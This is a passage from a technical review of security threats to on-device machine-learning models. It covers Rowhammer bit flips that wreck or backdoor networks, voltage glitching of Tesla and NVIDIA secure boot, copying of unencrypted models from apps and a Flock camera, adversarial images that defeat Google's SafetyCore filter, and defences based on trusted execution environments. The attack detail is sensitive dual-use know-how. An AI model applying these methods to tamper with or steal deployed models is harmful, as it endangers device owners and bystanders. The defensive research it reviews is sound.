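Software can also cause flips, through a method called Rowhammer. Most computers use DRAM as main memory, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell and refreshes the charges many times a second. The cells are packed tightly in rows, so opening one row repeatedly makes charge leak from its neighbours. If a cell loses enough charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. The attacker's program only has to access its own memory. Modern memory chips detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh the neighbours early, but they can track only a limited number of rows at once, and attackers have learned to exceed that limit.

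Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. They spent about 30 hours on each of four memory banks and got eight bit flips in total. They tried four of those flips on five image networks with 16-bit weights, moving each model around in memory so that the flip hit a different weight each time.

Two of the four flips landed on the top exponent bit. One of them cut the accuracy of ResNet50 on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories, from 80.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing. On average, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of a network's accuracy. The other two flips landed on fraction bits and reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Networks with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged, but only because none of the available flips landed on their top exponent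 bit.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the attacker's program shared the card with the victim's, the memory manager reassigned freed memory straight to the next program, and error correction was off. Two other NVIDIA processors, an A100 in the cloud and a laptop RTX 3080, showed no bit flips. Lin and colleagues found that turning on error correction would have stopped their attack but slowed AI programs by 3 to 10%.

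In 2026 the GPUThor attack showed that error correction does not fully protect graphics cards from Rowhammer. Earlier attacks on graphics cards had produced tens to hundreds of bit flips per gigabyte, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. GPUThor produced 72,000 to 377,000 with error correction off, as TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports. With error correction on, it still caused double errors, which the card could detect but not repair, and two triple errors, which the card miscorrected. It could also force an A6000 to reset about every two hours, ending every program on the card.

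According to a security notice from OSG (2026), a US research-computing network, NVIDIA now advises users to keep error correction on but not to treat it as a complete defence. A driver update alone does not solve the problem.

### What carries over to embedded memory

These were all workstation cards, which are unsuitable for a camera unit. But many edge devices use low-power DRAM, which may be easier to disturb. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which opening a row 4,800 times was enough to flip a bit in LPDDR4, a low-power type, compared with 10,000 times in ordinary DDR4. They needed at least 12,300 openings on the A6000. Other researchers have attacked low-power memory through the graphics processor built into an ARM chip.

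A microcontroller that keeps its whole model in conventional on-chip memory has no DRAM to hammer, but some other types of memory have related weaknesses. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) describes experiments in which repeated writes flipped neighbouring bits in resistive memory, and repeated file operations did the same in a type of NAND flash, which keeps files when the power is off. A flipped bit in a model file stored in flash could survive a restart, unlike one in DRAM.

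Access is probably the bigger obstacle for an attacker. Strangers may share a graphics card on a cloud server, but a camera unit normally runs only its manufacturer's software, so an attacker first has to get a program onto it. Oesch and colleagues' software attacker (A2) has already done this. Rowhammer could then let that program bypass the barriers between it and the model. Robots and vehicle computers that run other companies' applications are more exposed.

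Small devices also tend to use 8-bit weights, which should limit the damage from any one bit flip. For a long time, this seemed a good reason to worry less about these devices.

### The vulnerable part of a quantised network

Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, found the gap in this protection. A network with 8-bit weights doesn't store everything in 8 bits. Each output channel of a layer adds a constant, the bias, to its sum of products, and common software keeps biases as 32-bit integers to preserve accuracy. If a bias has scale *s*, flipping its bit number *k* (counting from zero) changes its value by

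*s* × 2ᵏ

With a scale of 0.0001, a flip in bit 30 changes the bias by about 107,000. The channel's output then stays at its maximum or minimum whatever the picture shows.

In ResNet18, flipping one random bit in these high-precision numbers reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a flip in the 8-bit weights. Weights made up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the bits in the six small networks tested, so a random fault usually hits a weight and does little harm. Quantisation therefore protects a model against random bit flips caused by neutrons, but not against an attacker who can target the biases.

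The researchers then ran the whole attack on an Intel server with ordinary DDR4 memory, without reading the model's weights. One target was a version of MobileNet trained to decide whether a picture contains a person, a task similar to the camera unit's. Its median accuracy fell from 85.4% to 50.2%, and guessing would give 50%. These figures don't show whether the damaged network reported a person in every picture, which would stop the robot, or in none.

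The attacker still needed a program on the same machine, knowledge of the network's structure and memory with enough weak cells. The server's memory had about 37 weak cells per million bits in the banks examined. Most published defences check only the weights, but the biases are so small that protecting them should add little overhead. A device could keep a second copy and compare the two, or hold the biases in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer does not affect.

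### Why an attack can fail on another memory chip

Small manufacturing variations determine which memory cells are weak, so every chip has a different set. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three DDR4 modules from different makers and found flippable bits in 7.1% of the pages (4-kilobyte blocks) on one module, 36.7% on another and 60.9% on the third. *TFL* (2026) notes that the first attack on the newer DDR5 memory worked on only one of ten modules, although a later attack was more reliable.

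An attack that needs to flip particular bits fails if those bits are not stored in weak memory cells. Abumandour and colleagues calculated the odds for memory with one weak cell per 100 million bits. An attacker with a gigabyte to search would have about a 0.26% chance of flipping one chosen bit and almost no chance of flipping 28 chosen bits. The chance of flipping at least one bit anywhere in the high-precision numbers would be about 95% or higher.

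Hammering also flips bits the attacker wanted to leave alone. OneFlip, an earlier attack, changes one bit to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears. In Roy and colleagues' tests on a small image network, OneFlip worked well on the least vulnerable memory module. On the most vulnerable one, the backdoor worked only 66.7% of the time, and accuracy on normal pictures fell from about 90% to 64.2%, a drop an owner might well notice.

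Roy and colleagues first mapped the weak cells, then placed the model so that the unwanted flips helped or did little damage. Their backdoor worked about 90% of the time on all three modules, while normal accuracy stayed above 83%.

For a manufacturer, this is less serious than model theft in one respect, because a map of weak cells applies to only one unit's memory. The manufacturer can also map the weak cells and keep the model off the pages that contain them. When Roy and colleagues tried this, the backdoor worked no better than the trigger pattern alone. On their worst module, however, this defence would make 60.9% of the memory unusable for model weights.

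### How a voltage drop gets past a signature check

Reloading the model removes a flipped weight from DRAM. A fault during secure boot can give the attacker control of the whole device.

Even with strong cryptography, a signature check usually ends in a simple decision to start the software or jump to an error routine. A processor's circuits have a fixed time to finish each step. A momentary drop in supply voltage slows them down, and the processor may read a wrong value or skip an instruction. If it skips the jump to the error routine, it starts the software even though the check failed.

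This method is called voltage glitching. Christian Werling used it on Tesla's entertainment computer, and Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* quotes him on the processor's reaction: "It has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code."

Most attempts fail, but a failure normally requires only a restart, and a small circuit can repeat the attempt automatically. The time it takes to succeed therefore matters more than the success rate.

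### The Nvidia Tegra X2

In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues tested the Tegra X2, an NVIDIA chip used in an earlier Tesla Autopilot computer and in Mercedes-Benz entertainment systems. They tested it on a developer module, not in a car.

The chip's built-in start-up program contains a hidden loader for NVIDIA's own tests. The loader runs any code that passes a simple checksum, without checking for a signature. Fuses, one-time switches inside the chip, turn this loader off in products for sale. The researchers turned it back on by disturbing the chip while it was checking the fuses. It took them about eight hours to find the right moment. After that, they could repeat the attack within ten seconds, and usually within two.

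The researchers now had the highest privileges on the chip and copied its entire start-up program and the keys that decrypt the next stage of software. The effect ends at the next restart, but the paper describes how a small circuit hidden in the device could repeat the glitch at every restart. An attacker could use such a circuit in a driving computer to change how the car reacts to people in the road. The researchers did not build one, though hobbyists have sold one for a games console with a related chip. NVIDIA reproduced the experiments, confirmed that the Tegra X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable, and told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures.

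### Tesla's Autopilot computer

In December 2023, three doctoral students at TU Berlin showed that glitching also worked on Tesla's own chips, which the company was using by then. The abstract of their talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), reports that they gained full control of the Autopilot computer and could extract its code and user data. They spent a few hundred euros on tools and bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*.

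The group then attacked the next generation, hardware 4. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues explain that a security processor compares Tesla's root certificate, on which all later signatures depend, with a fingerprint fixed in the chip. The researchers substituted their own certificate and glitched the comparison. The later checks still worked as designed, but they now accepted software signed by the researchers.

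The researchers succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or about once in 206. At 33 attempts a second, that is one success roughly every six seconds. They made all the attempts on one chip, so the rate may differ on others. The attack on hardware 4 was mostly the same as on hardware 3, and the researchers found no new protection against it. Tesla introduced hardware 4 in 2023, the year of the first talk, so its designers may have finished the chip before they knew about the problem.

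Control of the start-up process did not expose every secret:

| Key | Purpose | Could the researchers reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies the computer to Tesla's servers | Yes |
| Weight encryption key | Decrypts the driving models | Yes |
| Flash protection key | Decrypts the main storage | Uncertain |
| Chip's root key and its AES and HMAC keys | Protect or generate other keys | Apparently not |

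Some keys are safer than others because of how the chip handles them. A dedicated circuit loads the safest keys directly into hardware key slots, where software can use them but cannot read them. The board key and the weight encryption key pass through a processor's memory, and an attacker who controls that processor can copy them. The researchers therefore advise designers to use the slots wherever possible.

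The weight encryption key may be the most valuable key. Tesla's design keeps decrypted weights inside the accelerator's protected memory, but someone with the key could decrypt the model files elsewhere. Recovering the same weights from electromagnetic recordings would take far longer, if it is possible at all. Another computer might use a copy of the board key to impersonate the car's computer.

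### Crash investigators and the manufacturer

Kühnapfel and colleagues at TU Berlin argue that this access also benefits the public. The protection that shields Tesla's code from competitors also prevents independent investigators from obtaining camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain a crash. The group adds that outsiders could look for privacy violations and test the driving models for weaknesses, and warns that the opportunity for such analysis is closing.

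SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* reports that the researchers recovered a video with GPS coordinates that the car's previous owner had deleted. Without a break-in, the owner would have had little chance of learning that the recording still existed. But a thief who bought the same board from the same scrap dealer could have found it too.

Tesla has good reasons to keep people out of its driving computers. Its models are expensive to develop, and customers could use the same access to unlock paid features. Safety is a stronger reason, because altered firmware could injure people who never agreed to the experiment. Full control of the computer also weakens its recordings as evidence, whether or not a court would accept them, since anyone who can read them this way may also be able to change them.

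Investigators only need to read data, not install software. A manufacturer could give them a signed, read-only copy of the recordings and keep secure boot intact. This would help with crashes, but investigators would still depend on the manufacturer to include everything, and the deleted video shows why some investigators would not want to rely on that.

### Repairing a flaw in silicon

A manufacturer can often use an update to fix software that runs later in start-up. heise online's *AI platforms* describes a flaw in the start-up firmware of NVIDIA's Jetson and IGX Orin modules. Exploiting it also required physical access, and NVIDIA released a patch. The first start-up program is part of the silicon, so an update cannot replace it. The Tegra X2 accepts small patches through its fuses, but Bittner and colleagues did not think firmware patches could easily prevent their attack.

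For existing chips, NVIDIA suggested making the circuit board harder to tamper with. A manufacturer can cover the voltage lines with resin that resists heat and solvents, fit permanent metal shields, and add capacitors to the board to smooth out brief voltage drops. These measures make each attack slower and more expensive, but they may not stop someone who wants the secrets of a single chip, since the attacker can move the chip to another board.

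A new chip can include sensors that detect a sudden voltage drop and shut the system down. Its software can repeat important checks and represent "valid" and "invalid" with values that differ in many bits, so that a single bit flip cannot turn one into the other. Bittner and colleagues recommend both detection and redundancy, because neither catches every fault. Electromagnetic pulses can also disturb a chip without touching its power supply.

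Like a tamper alarm, such a sensor can cause needless stops if it is too sensitive, for example when a motor starts nearby. If it is not sensitive enough, it will miss some attacks. The manufacturer has to test the sensitivity setting on the actual product with the motors running.

Manufacturers can also limit how much an attacker gains from one device by giving every unit its own keys. A server can then reject stolen keys without cutting off the rest of the fleet. But every unit already sold still contains the vulnerable chip, and only new hardware removes it.

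## Inspections of deployed products: how well models and firmware are protected

The researchers who attacked Tesla's computer needed a voltage glitch because the chip checked its software before running it. Some products never make that check. A bench experiment measures how much effort it takes to defeat a protection, often on a board the researchers set up themselves. An inspection starts from the product as customers receive it, and can show whether the manufacturer switched the protection on.

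### Counting models in phone apps

Phone apps are the easiest products to survey because anyone can download them by the thousand. An Android app package is an archive of files, so a program can unpack it, look for files in known model formats and test whether their contents are readable. If they are, an attacker can obtain every layer and weight by copying the file, without measuring or guessing anything.

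*SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) traces these scans back to 2019, when Xu and colleagues extracted 211 models from 16,500 apps on Google Play. Developers had encrypted 19.2% of the models and obfuscated 39.2%, making the files hard to interpret. In 2021 Sun and colleagues used a tool called ModelXRay to scan a larger collection from three app stores. Between 34% and 76% of the models had no protection, depending on the store. One model appeared in more than 80 apps.

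Nayan and colleagues then ran ModelXRay on about 210,000 app packages dating from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. They could copy 33.83% of the distinct models in readable form, or 48.81% of all models counting duplicates. The success rate rose over the period, although developers had more defences to choose from.

The two percentages differ because developers reuse readable models more often. On these rounded totals, each readable model appeared in an average of about eight packages, and each of the others in about four. Some of the reused models are probably public ones that nobody had a reason to hide, so these figures don't show that a third of all developers leave trade secrets unprotected.

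The extra computation is unlikely to be why developers leave models unencrypted, since a Pixel 6 phone decrypted a one-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds. Nayan and colleagues suspect that the available tools are part of the problem. Most commercial protections work only with one vendor's products. The few from researchers focus on Google's TensorFlow software, but only about 7% of the collected models were pure TensorFlow models. Some developers also undermined their encryption by carelessly shipping the key in the same package as the model.

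### From a copied file to a fooled app

A stolen model file is not always useful, because the thief has to work out what input it takes and what its output means. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) describes the whole process for SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024 to detect nudity in pictures so that Google Messages can blur them. The researchers, who work for the French company Skyld AI, found the model unencrypted among the service's files on a Pixel 6.

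The model took a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and returned four scores. The researchers tested explicit and harmless pictures and found that explicit ones pushed some scores above 0.5. The weights were 8-bit whole numbers, which do not directly allow the calculations normally used to design adversarial examples. But the file also contained the scale and offset needed to convert them back into approximate weights. Guyomard and colleagues used these to build a 32-bit copy and observed no significant difference from the original, so quantisation had not prevented them from reproducing the model.

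The researchers used their copy of the model to make small changes to three harmless pictures, and Google Messages blurred all three. They write that the same method can get explicit pictures through unblurred, but for ethical reasons they published no example. They give no success rate, and ordinary picture compression would remove part of the changes, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Android phones share the same model, so a copy from one phone is enough to prepare pictures for all of them.

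### Apple's models: readable but sealed

Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined the models that Apple ships in its operating systems for tasks such as filtering text messages and predicting when to finish charging a battery. They collected 1,137 model files and related items from six system images, an iPhone X and a virtual iPhone. Of these, 368 (32%) contained readable weights.

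That is close to the 33.83% for Android apps, but the Apple count includes copies of the same model on several platforms, whereas the Android figure leaves out duplicates. Agyemang and colleagues checked only a sample of each file and call their result a lower bound. However, for 43 of the 281 blocks of weights they classed as readable, the sample contained only a single repeated value, which is weak evidence that the block holds weights.

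Apple protects these files differently, by storing them with the operating system on a sealed volume, a read-only part of storage that the device verifies at start-up. Someone with enough access can read the models, but any changes are lost after a restart. The volume therefore protects the models' integrity but does little to keep them confidential. This seems reasonable for a battery predictor, but it would be a worse choice for the camera unit in the robot cell, where being able to read the model helps an attacker design a pattern that the unit overlooks.

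### Changing 16 bytes of a stored model

Agyemang and colleagues also tested what happens when the seal no longer protects the models. One of Apple's models, which helps decide how to present suggestions to the user, has a weight file of 208 bytes. The researchers overwrote four of its weights, 16 bytes in all, with extreme values. The output changed from "group these events" to "show the most recent" on seven of eight test inputs, and became a tie on the eighth. In another model, which predicts whether a user will engage with a widget, they reversed the signs of weights in 64 bytes of the last layer. Every test output changed from "not engaged" to "engaged".

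The sixteen changed bytes were about 8% of that tiny file, so a large image network might need a bigger or better-chosen change. The reason the edit worked is more relevant to other products. The researchers found nothing that checked the weights when the system loaded them, so any change in a valid format took effect. Comparing each file with a stored fingerprint at loading would have caught all these edits with little computation.

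Agyemang and colleagues needed considerable access. They worked on a virtual device, not a physical phone, that had been jailbroken, meaning its built-in software restrictions had been removed. They had the highest privileges on it and had suspended the seal until the next restart. On an ordinary iPhone, an attacker with the highest privileges could read the models but not rewrite the sealed ones. To make a change permanent, the attacker would have to control the start-up process, as the TU Berlin group did on Tesla's computer. The researchers loaded the altered models themselves and did not observe any part of the system acting on the false predictions. They did not report the missing check to Apple, because exploiting it requires so much access.

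Misleading a model from outside was far easier. Inserting invisible characters into text messages changed the label that one of Apple's spam filters gave to 13 of 20 test messages, and an attacker only has to send a text to do this.

If secure boot on the camera unit covers the firmware but not the model file, someone who can write to the unit's storage does not need Rowhammer to alter the model. They can choose which weights to change and what values to give them, and the changes remain after a restart.

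### Why phones are only a partial guide

No public store offers the firmware of factory cameras, cars and infusion pumps for bulk download. Inspectors usually have to obtain a unit, open it and read its memory, so they learn about one product at a time.

The share of unprotected models could be lower or higher in products such as cameras and cars than on phones. The maker of a camera unit chooses the chip and operating system and can tie the model's encryption key to the hardware, while an app developer has to work within a phone that somebody else designed. Tesla encrypts its driving models. But a phone usually stays with its owner and receives regular security fixes, whereas a roadside camera stays on a pole for years, where strangers can reach it with a ladder.

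### The stolen Flock camera

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles for police forces across the United States. In September 2026, a group calling itself stegan0gram announced that it had taken down a camera from above a road and copied almost all of its data. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group gave the files to the news site 404 Media and to the nonprofit Distributed Denial of Secrets, which shared them with WIRED. Reporters at 404 Media and WIRED examined the files together and published their articles on 16 September.

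The camera is an edge device that runs Android on a processor similar to those in mid-range phones, with about 20 apps built by Flock. According to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026), the camera selects useful frames, crops them and uploads them over the mobile network, while plates appear to be read on Flock's servers. The camera's software also detects people, and in tests on the recovered clips it found them in 11 videos, all riding motorcycles. The plate detector sometimes mistook other graphics for plates, including a flag patch on a saddlebag. The investigators found no evidence of active facial recognition.

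Flock had described its cameras as protected by on-device encryption, which was partly true. The storage was divided into partitions, some of them unencrypted, and one of these held a key to an area containing much of the video and many of the still images the camera had taken. This area included 27,321 silent video clips of one to two seconds each, or roughly 8 to 15 hours of footage. Logs covering about 21 days also recorded 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles, a count of images taken rather than images still stored.

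The product's encryption worked on much of the most sensitive storage, which the hackers could not open. The recordings were exposed because their key was stored where anyone holding the camera could read it, much like the keys that some app developers ship with their models.

SimeonOnSecurity's *50+ Critical Security Vulnerabilities Expose Nation’s Largest Private Surveillance Network*, a post on a blog openly hostile to Flock, adds details from the published files. It describes login credentials for Flock's servers stored as plain text, and a server key built into all of the company's apps on the camera. It also reports that Flock built the camera's software in June 2025 on a version of Android whose last security fixes dated from June 2018. These details need confirmation from a less partisan source. If they are right, the server key could matter more than the clips, which come from one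 road. A key shared by every camera might give access to systems that serve the whole fleet, unless Flock has since withdrawn it.

Flock replied that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal. It also said it had received no report through its disclosure process. In the statement quoted by SimeonOnSecurity, it added that "we do not have enough detail to assess the claims being made."

Flock had taken a more specific position in 2025, after the security researcher Jon Gaines documented flaws that could give an attacker full control of one of its plate readers. The company acknowledged the findings, but said that an attacker would need physical access to the device and that the device kept images only briefly after uploading them. The stolen camera also involved physical access, since nobody broke in over the network. However, the need for physical access offers little reassurance when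 the cameras are installed beside public roads.

The claim that the camera stores images only briefly looks weaker. According to TechSpot, the recovered footage seems to contradict it. The logs also cast doubt on it, with more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution images when the storage was full. A camera that deletes its images soon after upload should rarely run out of space, though a poor mobile connection could have delayed the uploads.

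### Security features left off

The camera's encryption was switched on. However, according to public vulnerability records listed by SimeonOnSecurity, Flock shipped another product, the Bravo, with secure boot disabled and its bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) unlocked. The Bravo is a box that runs AI on the feeds from several cameras. The TU Berlin group had to glitch Tesla's signature check, but an attacker who can write new firmware to a box without secure boot has no such check to defeat.

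Gaines and another researcher also found live feeds from Flock's Condor cameras on the open internet, many of them through a search engine for connected devices. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reports that the feeds showed playgrounds and parking lots and could be watched without a username or password. Chip-level protection does not help against this kind of exposure, and it would not have helped in the 2021 Verkada break-in.

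### Plain copying and the advanced methods

Nayan and colleagues did more than count readable files. They also took published extraction tools and tried them on models from real apps.

| Method | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the file from the app package | ModelXRay | Copied 33.83% of about 3,000 different models |
| Reading the decrypted model from memory while the app runs | ModelXtractor | Recovered no complete, useful model from 10 encrypted ones |
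| Inferring the structure from memory traffic | DeepSniffer | Matched its published results, but failed on models from real apps |
| Inferring weights with Rowhammer | DeepSteal | Did not run, because it supports only four outdated types of hardware |
| Training an imitation on the model's answers | ML-Doctor | Reached 92–94% accuracy in its original test, but could not load any of 8 models from real apps |

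Most of these failures had mundane causes. Some apps would not start their AI functions without a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. Some tools required a file format or a log that the real models did not have. If a published project's code did not work at once, two graduate students spent up to a week on it before the team classed the project as not reproducible.

An attacker who wants one valuable model can spend longer than a week and can open a bank account. The results are therefore good evidence that the advanced methods do not work on thousands of products at once, but they do little to show that an encrypted model is safe from a determined attacker. Guyomard and colleagues note that an encrypted model has to be decrypted before it can run, and that someone with privileged access to the device can intercept it then. They did not need to do this with SafetyCore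 because the file was readable.

Recovering a few hundred weights from a chip's electromagnetic signal took days of recording and computing, whereas copying an unprotected model file takes seconds. A manufacturer therefore gains most by encrypting the model, keeping the key in hardware and turning on secure boot. Shielding against probes is worth paying for only after that. Once those basic protections are in place, physical attacks may be the easiest ones left, and the laboratory measurements of these attacks become the relevant evidence.

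Academic work on defending on-device AI has concentrated on theft of intellectual property and neglected adversarial attacks. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 publications from 2019 to 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers did. General defences such as adversarial training exist, but the review covers only work on AI that runs on the device. Theft may well be the main worry for a company selling a photo filter, but someone standing next to a robot arm has more reason to care whether a printed pattern can hide a person from its camera.

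### Which products get opened

The Flock and SafetyCore cases can't be assumed to be typical, because researchers who fail to open a product seldom publish the attempt. Published reports therefore over-represent products that were easy to open. Motive also affects which products are inspected. The group that took the Flock camera said it wanted to find the secrets of those who were spying on people, and a maker of hospital pumps is unlikely to attract the same attention, however weakly its products are protected.

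This bias affects the app scans less, because they include protected models as well as readable ones. They have a smaller bias of their own. A scanner recognises models by their format and the software that runs them, so it may miss well-hidden models and overstate the share of unprotected ones.

Opening a single unit provides strong evidence about its product line. Cameras that run the same software probably store their keys in the same place, so one stolen camera reveals much about the design of the others. It reveals less about settings that vary between installations, such as whether a city has changed the password.

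To estimate how common these failures are, researchers would have to choose the products before knowing how they perform, spend the same time on each, and publish the failed attempts too. A manufacturer can do something similar on a small scale by taking a few units from the warehouse and paying outsiders to try to read the models and firmware from them. Units from the engineering department would be unsuitable because engineers often leave debug connections open and security checks off on their boards.

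## Tests of protective measures: what they stop and what they cost

Encryption protects a model file in storage, but not the decrypted weights that an ordinary accelerator needs. Microsoft therefore distinguishes between theft at rest, when an attacker takes the model from stored files and keys, and theft at run time, when an attacker controls a process that holds the decrypted model.

*Offline Model Guard*, a 2020 prototype for Arm chips, dealt with both for a small model. The device first proved through attestation that its trusted execution environment (TEE) was genuine. It then received the encrypted model and decrypted it only inside the TEE. The prototype recognised spoken keywords in real time on a development board, without a network connection.

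Where no suitable TEE is available, a developer can scramble the model in software. Huang and colleagues report that one such tool, DynaMO, reduced the weights an attacker could extract from 98.76% of the total to 52.52%, and increased working memory use by 28.1%. They also explain that this approach offers limited protection because the scrambled parts must still combine into the original function whenever the app runs, so someone who watches it run can piece the model together.

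### Why a small TEE holds only part of a model

An image network is a much heavier load than a keyword detector. Most TEEs run on the main processor and cannot use the accelerator. On edge devices they also have little protected memory, which *Amulet* (2025) identifies as the main bottleneck.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) measured the slowdown on a desktop computer. ResNet18, a common image network, processed 289 images a second on an unprotected graphics card and 7.7 inside Intel's TEE. The larger VGG16 fell from 103 images a second to 1.6. At that rate, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about a metre between images, so a camera unit that slow could not guard a robot cell.

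The slowdown is smaller if the accelerator can join the protected area. TZ-LLM (Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs a whole language model inside TrustZone, the TEE built into many Arm chips, and lets the TEE control the neural accelerator. The first word took 5.2 to 28.3% longer than without protection, and later words 1.3 to 4.9% longer. This slowdown is modest, but the chip and its drivers have to support the arrangement, and Huang and colleagues find no widely adopted software that makes it easy for developers. Some NVIDIA server processors have their own protected mode, but one of these cost about $30,000 in June 2024 (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *TEESlice*), which is too expensive for a camera.

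### DarkneTZ and the attack with public models

Most researchers therefore tried to split the model. *DarkneTZ* (2020) keeps the layers that reveal most about the training data, usually the last ones, in TrustZone's protected memory and runs the rest outside it. Protecting one layer slowed the network by about 3%, and filling the protected memory slowed it by about 10%.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well DarkneTZ and four other ways of splitting a model resist an attacker who controls the operating system (level A2 in Oesch and colleagues' scheme). The attacker downloads the public model that the developer fine-tuned and replaces its layers with whatever the device exposes, keeping the public weights where the device's are hidden. The attacker then trains this hybrid on the device's answers to a set of queries less than 1% of the size of the original training set.

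The table shows how accurate the resulting copy of ResNet18 was on CIFAR-10, a test with ten kinds of picture. The last column gives the accuracy of copies relative to that of a copy made when the TEE holds the whole model, averaged over 12 combinations of network and dataset.

| Scheme | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the copy | Average, relative to full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28× |
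| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 87.55% | 3.92× |
| Serdab | First four layers | 93.94% | 4.03× |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 89.92% | 3.91× |
| SOTER | 20% of layers, chosen at random | 92.61% | 3.76× |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps; disguises the other weights | 91.58% | 4.28× |
| TEESlice | Everything trained on private data | 31.40% | 1.23× |
| Full protection | Whole model | 19.88% | 1.00× |

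The five older schemes barely hindered the attacker. ShadowNet was on average no better than leaving the model unprotected, because the attacker used the public model to recover 95% of the disguised weights.

When Zhang and colleagues shielded more of the last layers to prevent copying, they had to put the entire network in the TEE in 8 of the 12 cases to match full protection. DarkneTZ was originally meant to stop membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. That required shielding only about 17% of the computation on average, though this is more than the single layer in the table.

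### How TEESlice separates public from private weights

Zhang and colleagues attributed the failures to developers training the whole network on private data before dividing it, by which time private information had spread through every layer. Their design, TEESlice, divides the network first. It attaches small extra layers (slices) to a fixed public model (the backbone) and trains only the slices on private data. It then removes the least useful slices, one group at a time, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original's. The slices run in the TEE, and the backbone's heavy multiplications run on the graphics processor, which holds nothing secret.

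The data passing between the two still needs protection, since it depends on the private slices and the user's input. The TEE adds a random number *r* to each value *h* before sending it out, and removes the effect afterwards. For a layer *g* that only multiplies and adds products,

*g*(*h*) = *g*(*h* + *r*) − *g*(*r*), with all sums taken modulo a large prime *p*

Suppose the public weight is 3, the private value is 5, *r* is 40 and *p* is 101. The graphics processor receives 5 + 40 = 45 and returns 3 × 45 = 135, which is 34 modulo 101. The TEE subtracts 3 × 40 = 120, which is 19 modulo 101, and gets 15, the product of 3 and 5. The TEE can calculate 3 × 40 beforehand, so the correction takes little time.

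The TEE can also check whether the graphics processor multiplied correctly. It picks a random vector *s*, calculates *Ws* once in advance, and then compares

(*h*ᵀ*W*)*s* with *h*ᵀ(*Ws*)

A wrong result is very unlikely to pass the check. For the camera unit, this check may be more useful than the secrecy, because software that tampers with the accelerator's results could make the cell look empty.

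On average, only 4.95% of the computation had to run in the TEE. With its ResNet18 backbone, TEESlice processed 47 to 65 images a second, six to eight times as many as the fully protected network but about a fifth as many as the unprotected one. These figures also come from a desktop. On an embedded chip, these ratios could be higher or lower, because both the TEE and the accelerator are weaker.

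Li and colleagues later extended the method to language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which stores the adjustment in two narrow matrices. Neither their study nor the earlier one covers side channels or physical attacks. That exclusion matters here because when the private part of a model is concentrated in a few small slices, an attacker with a probe would need to recover less.

### Disguising the weights

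TEESlice requires a manufacturer to rebuild and retrain its model. Several groups have tried to protect a finished model instead, by giving the accelerator disguised weights and having the TEE correct the results. *MirageNet* (2026), a recent example, does almost all the computation outside the TEE.

A weight matrix can be seen as a set of arrows, one for each column. Early schemes disguised the arrows by changing their lengths and shuffling their order. In 2025 Wang and colleagues pointed out that neither step changes an arrow's direction, and that fine-tuning turns it only slightly from its direction in the public model. Their attack, ArrowMatch, compares directions to match each disguised arrow to its public counterpart.

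The same group proposed a remedy, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret arrow *v* to each column *w*ᵢ:

*w̄*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

The TEE holds *p*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ and *v*. For an input *x*, it multiplies *x* by *v* once, then subtracts *q*ᵢ times that product from each output and divides the difference by *p*ᵢ. Huang and colleagues report that this made inference 46% slower than a split without disguise.

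Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026, about a year after it was introduced, without querying the protected model (*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*). ArrowCloak's added components all lie along the same direction, so a standard matrix calculation (singular value decomposition) can estimate that direction from the disguised weights and remove it. The remaining weights are close enough to the public model's for matching to work again. The attack recovered 99.92 to 100% of the hidden order across six tests. On three classification tasks, the reconstructed models agreed with the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of inputs.

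ArrowCloak came with a mathematical argument that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem on which some modern encryption rests. Liu and colleagues found that the argument was backwards. It showed how to rewrite the recovery problem to look like Learning with Errors, but a proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors.

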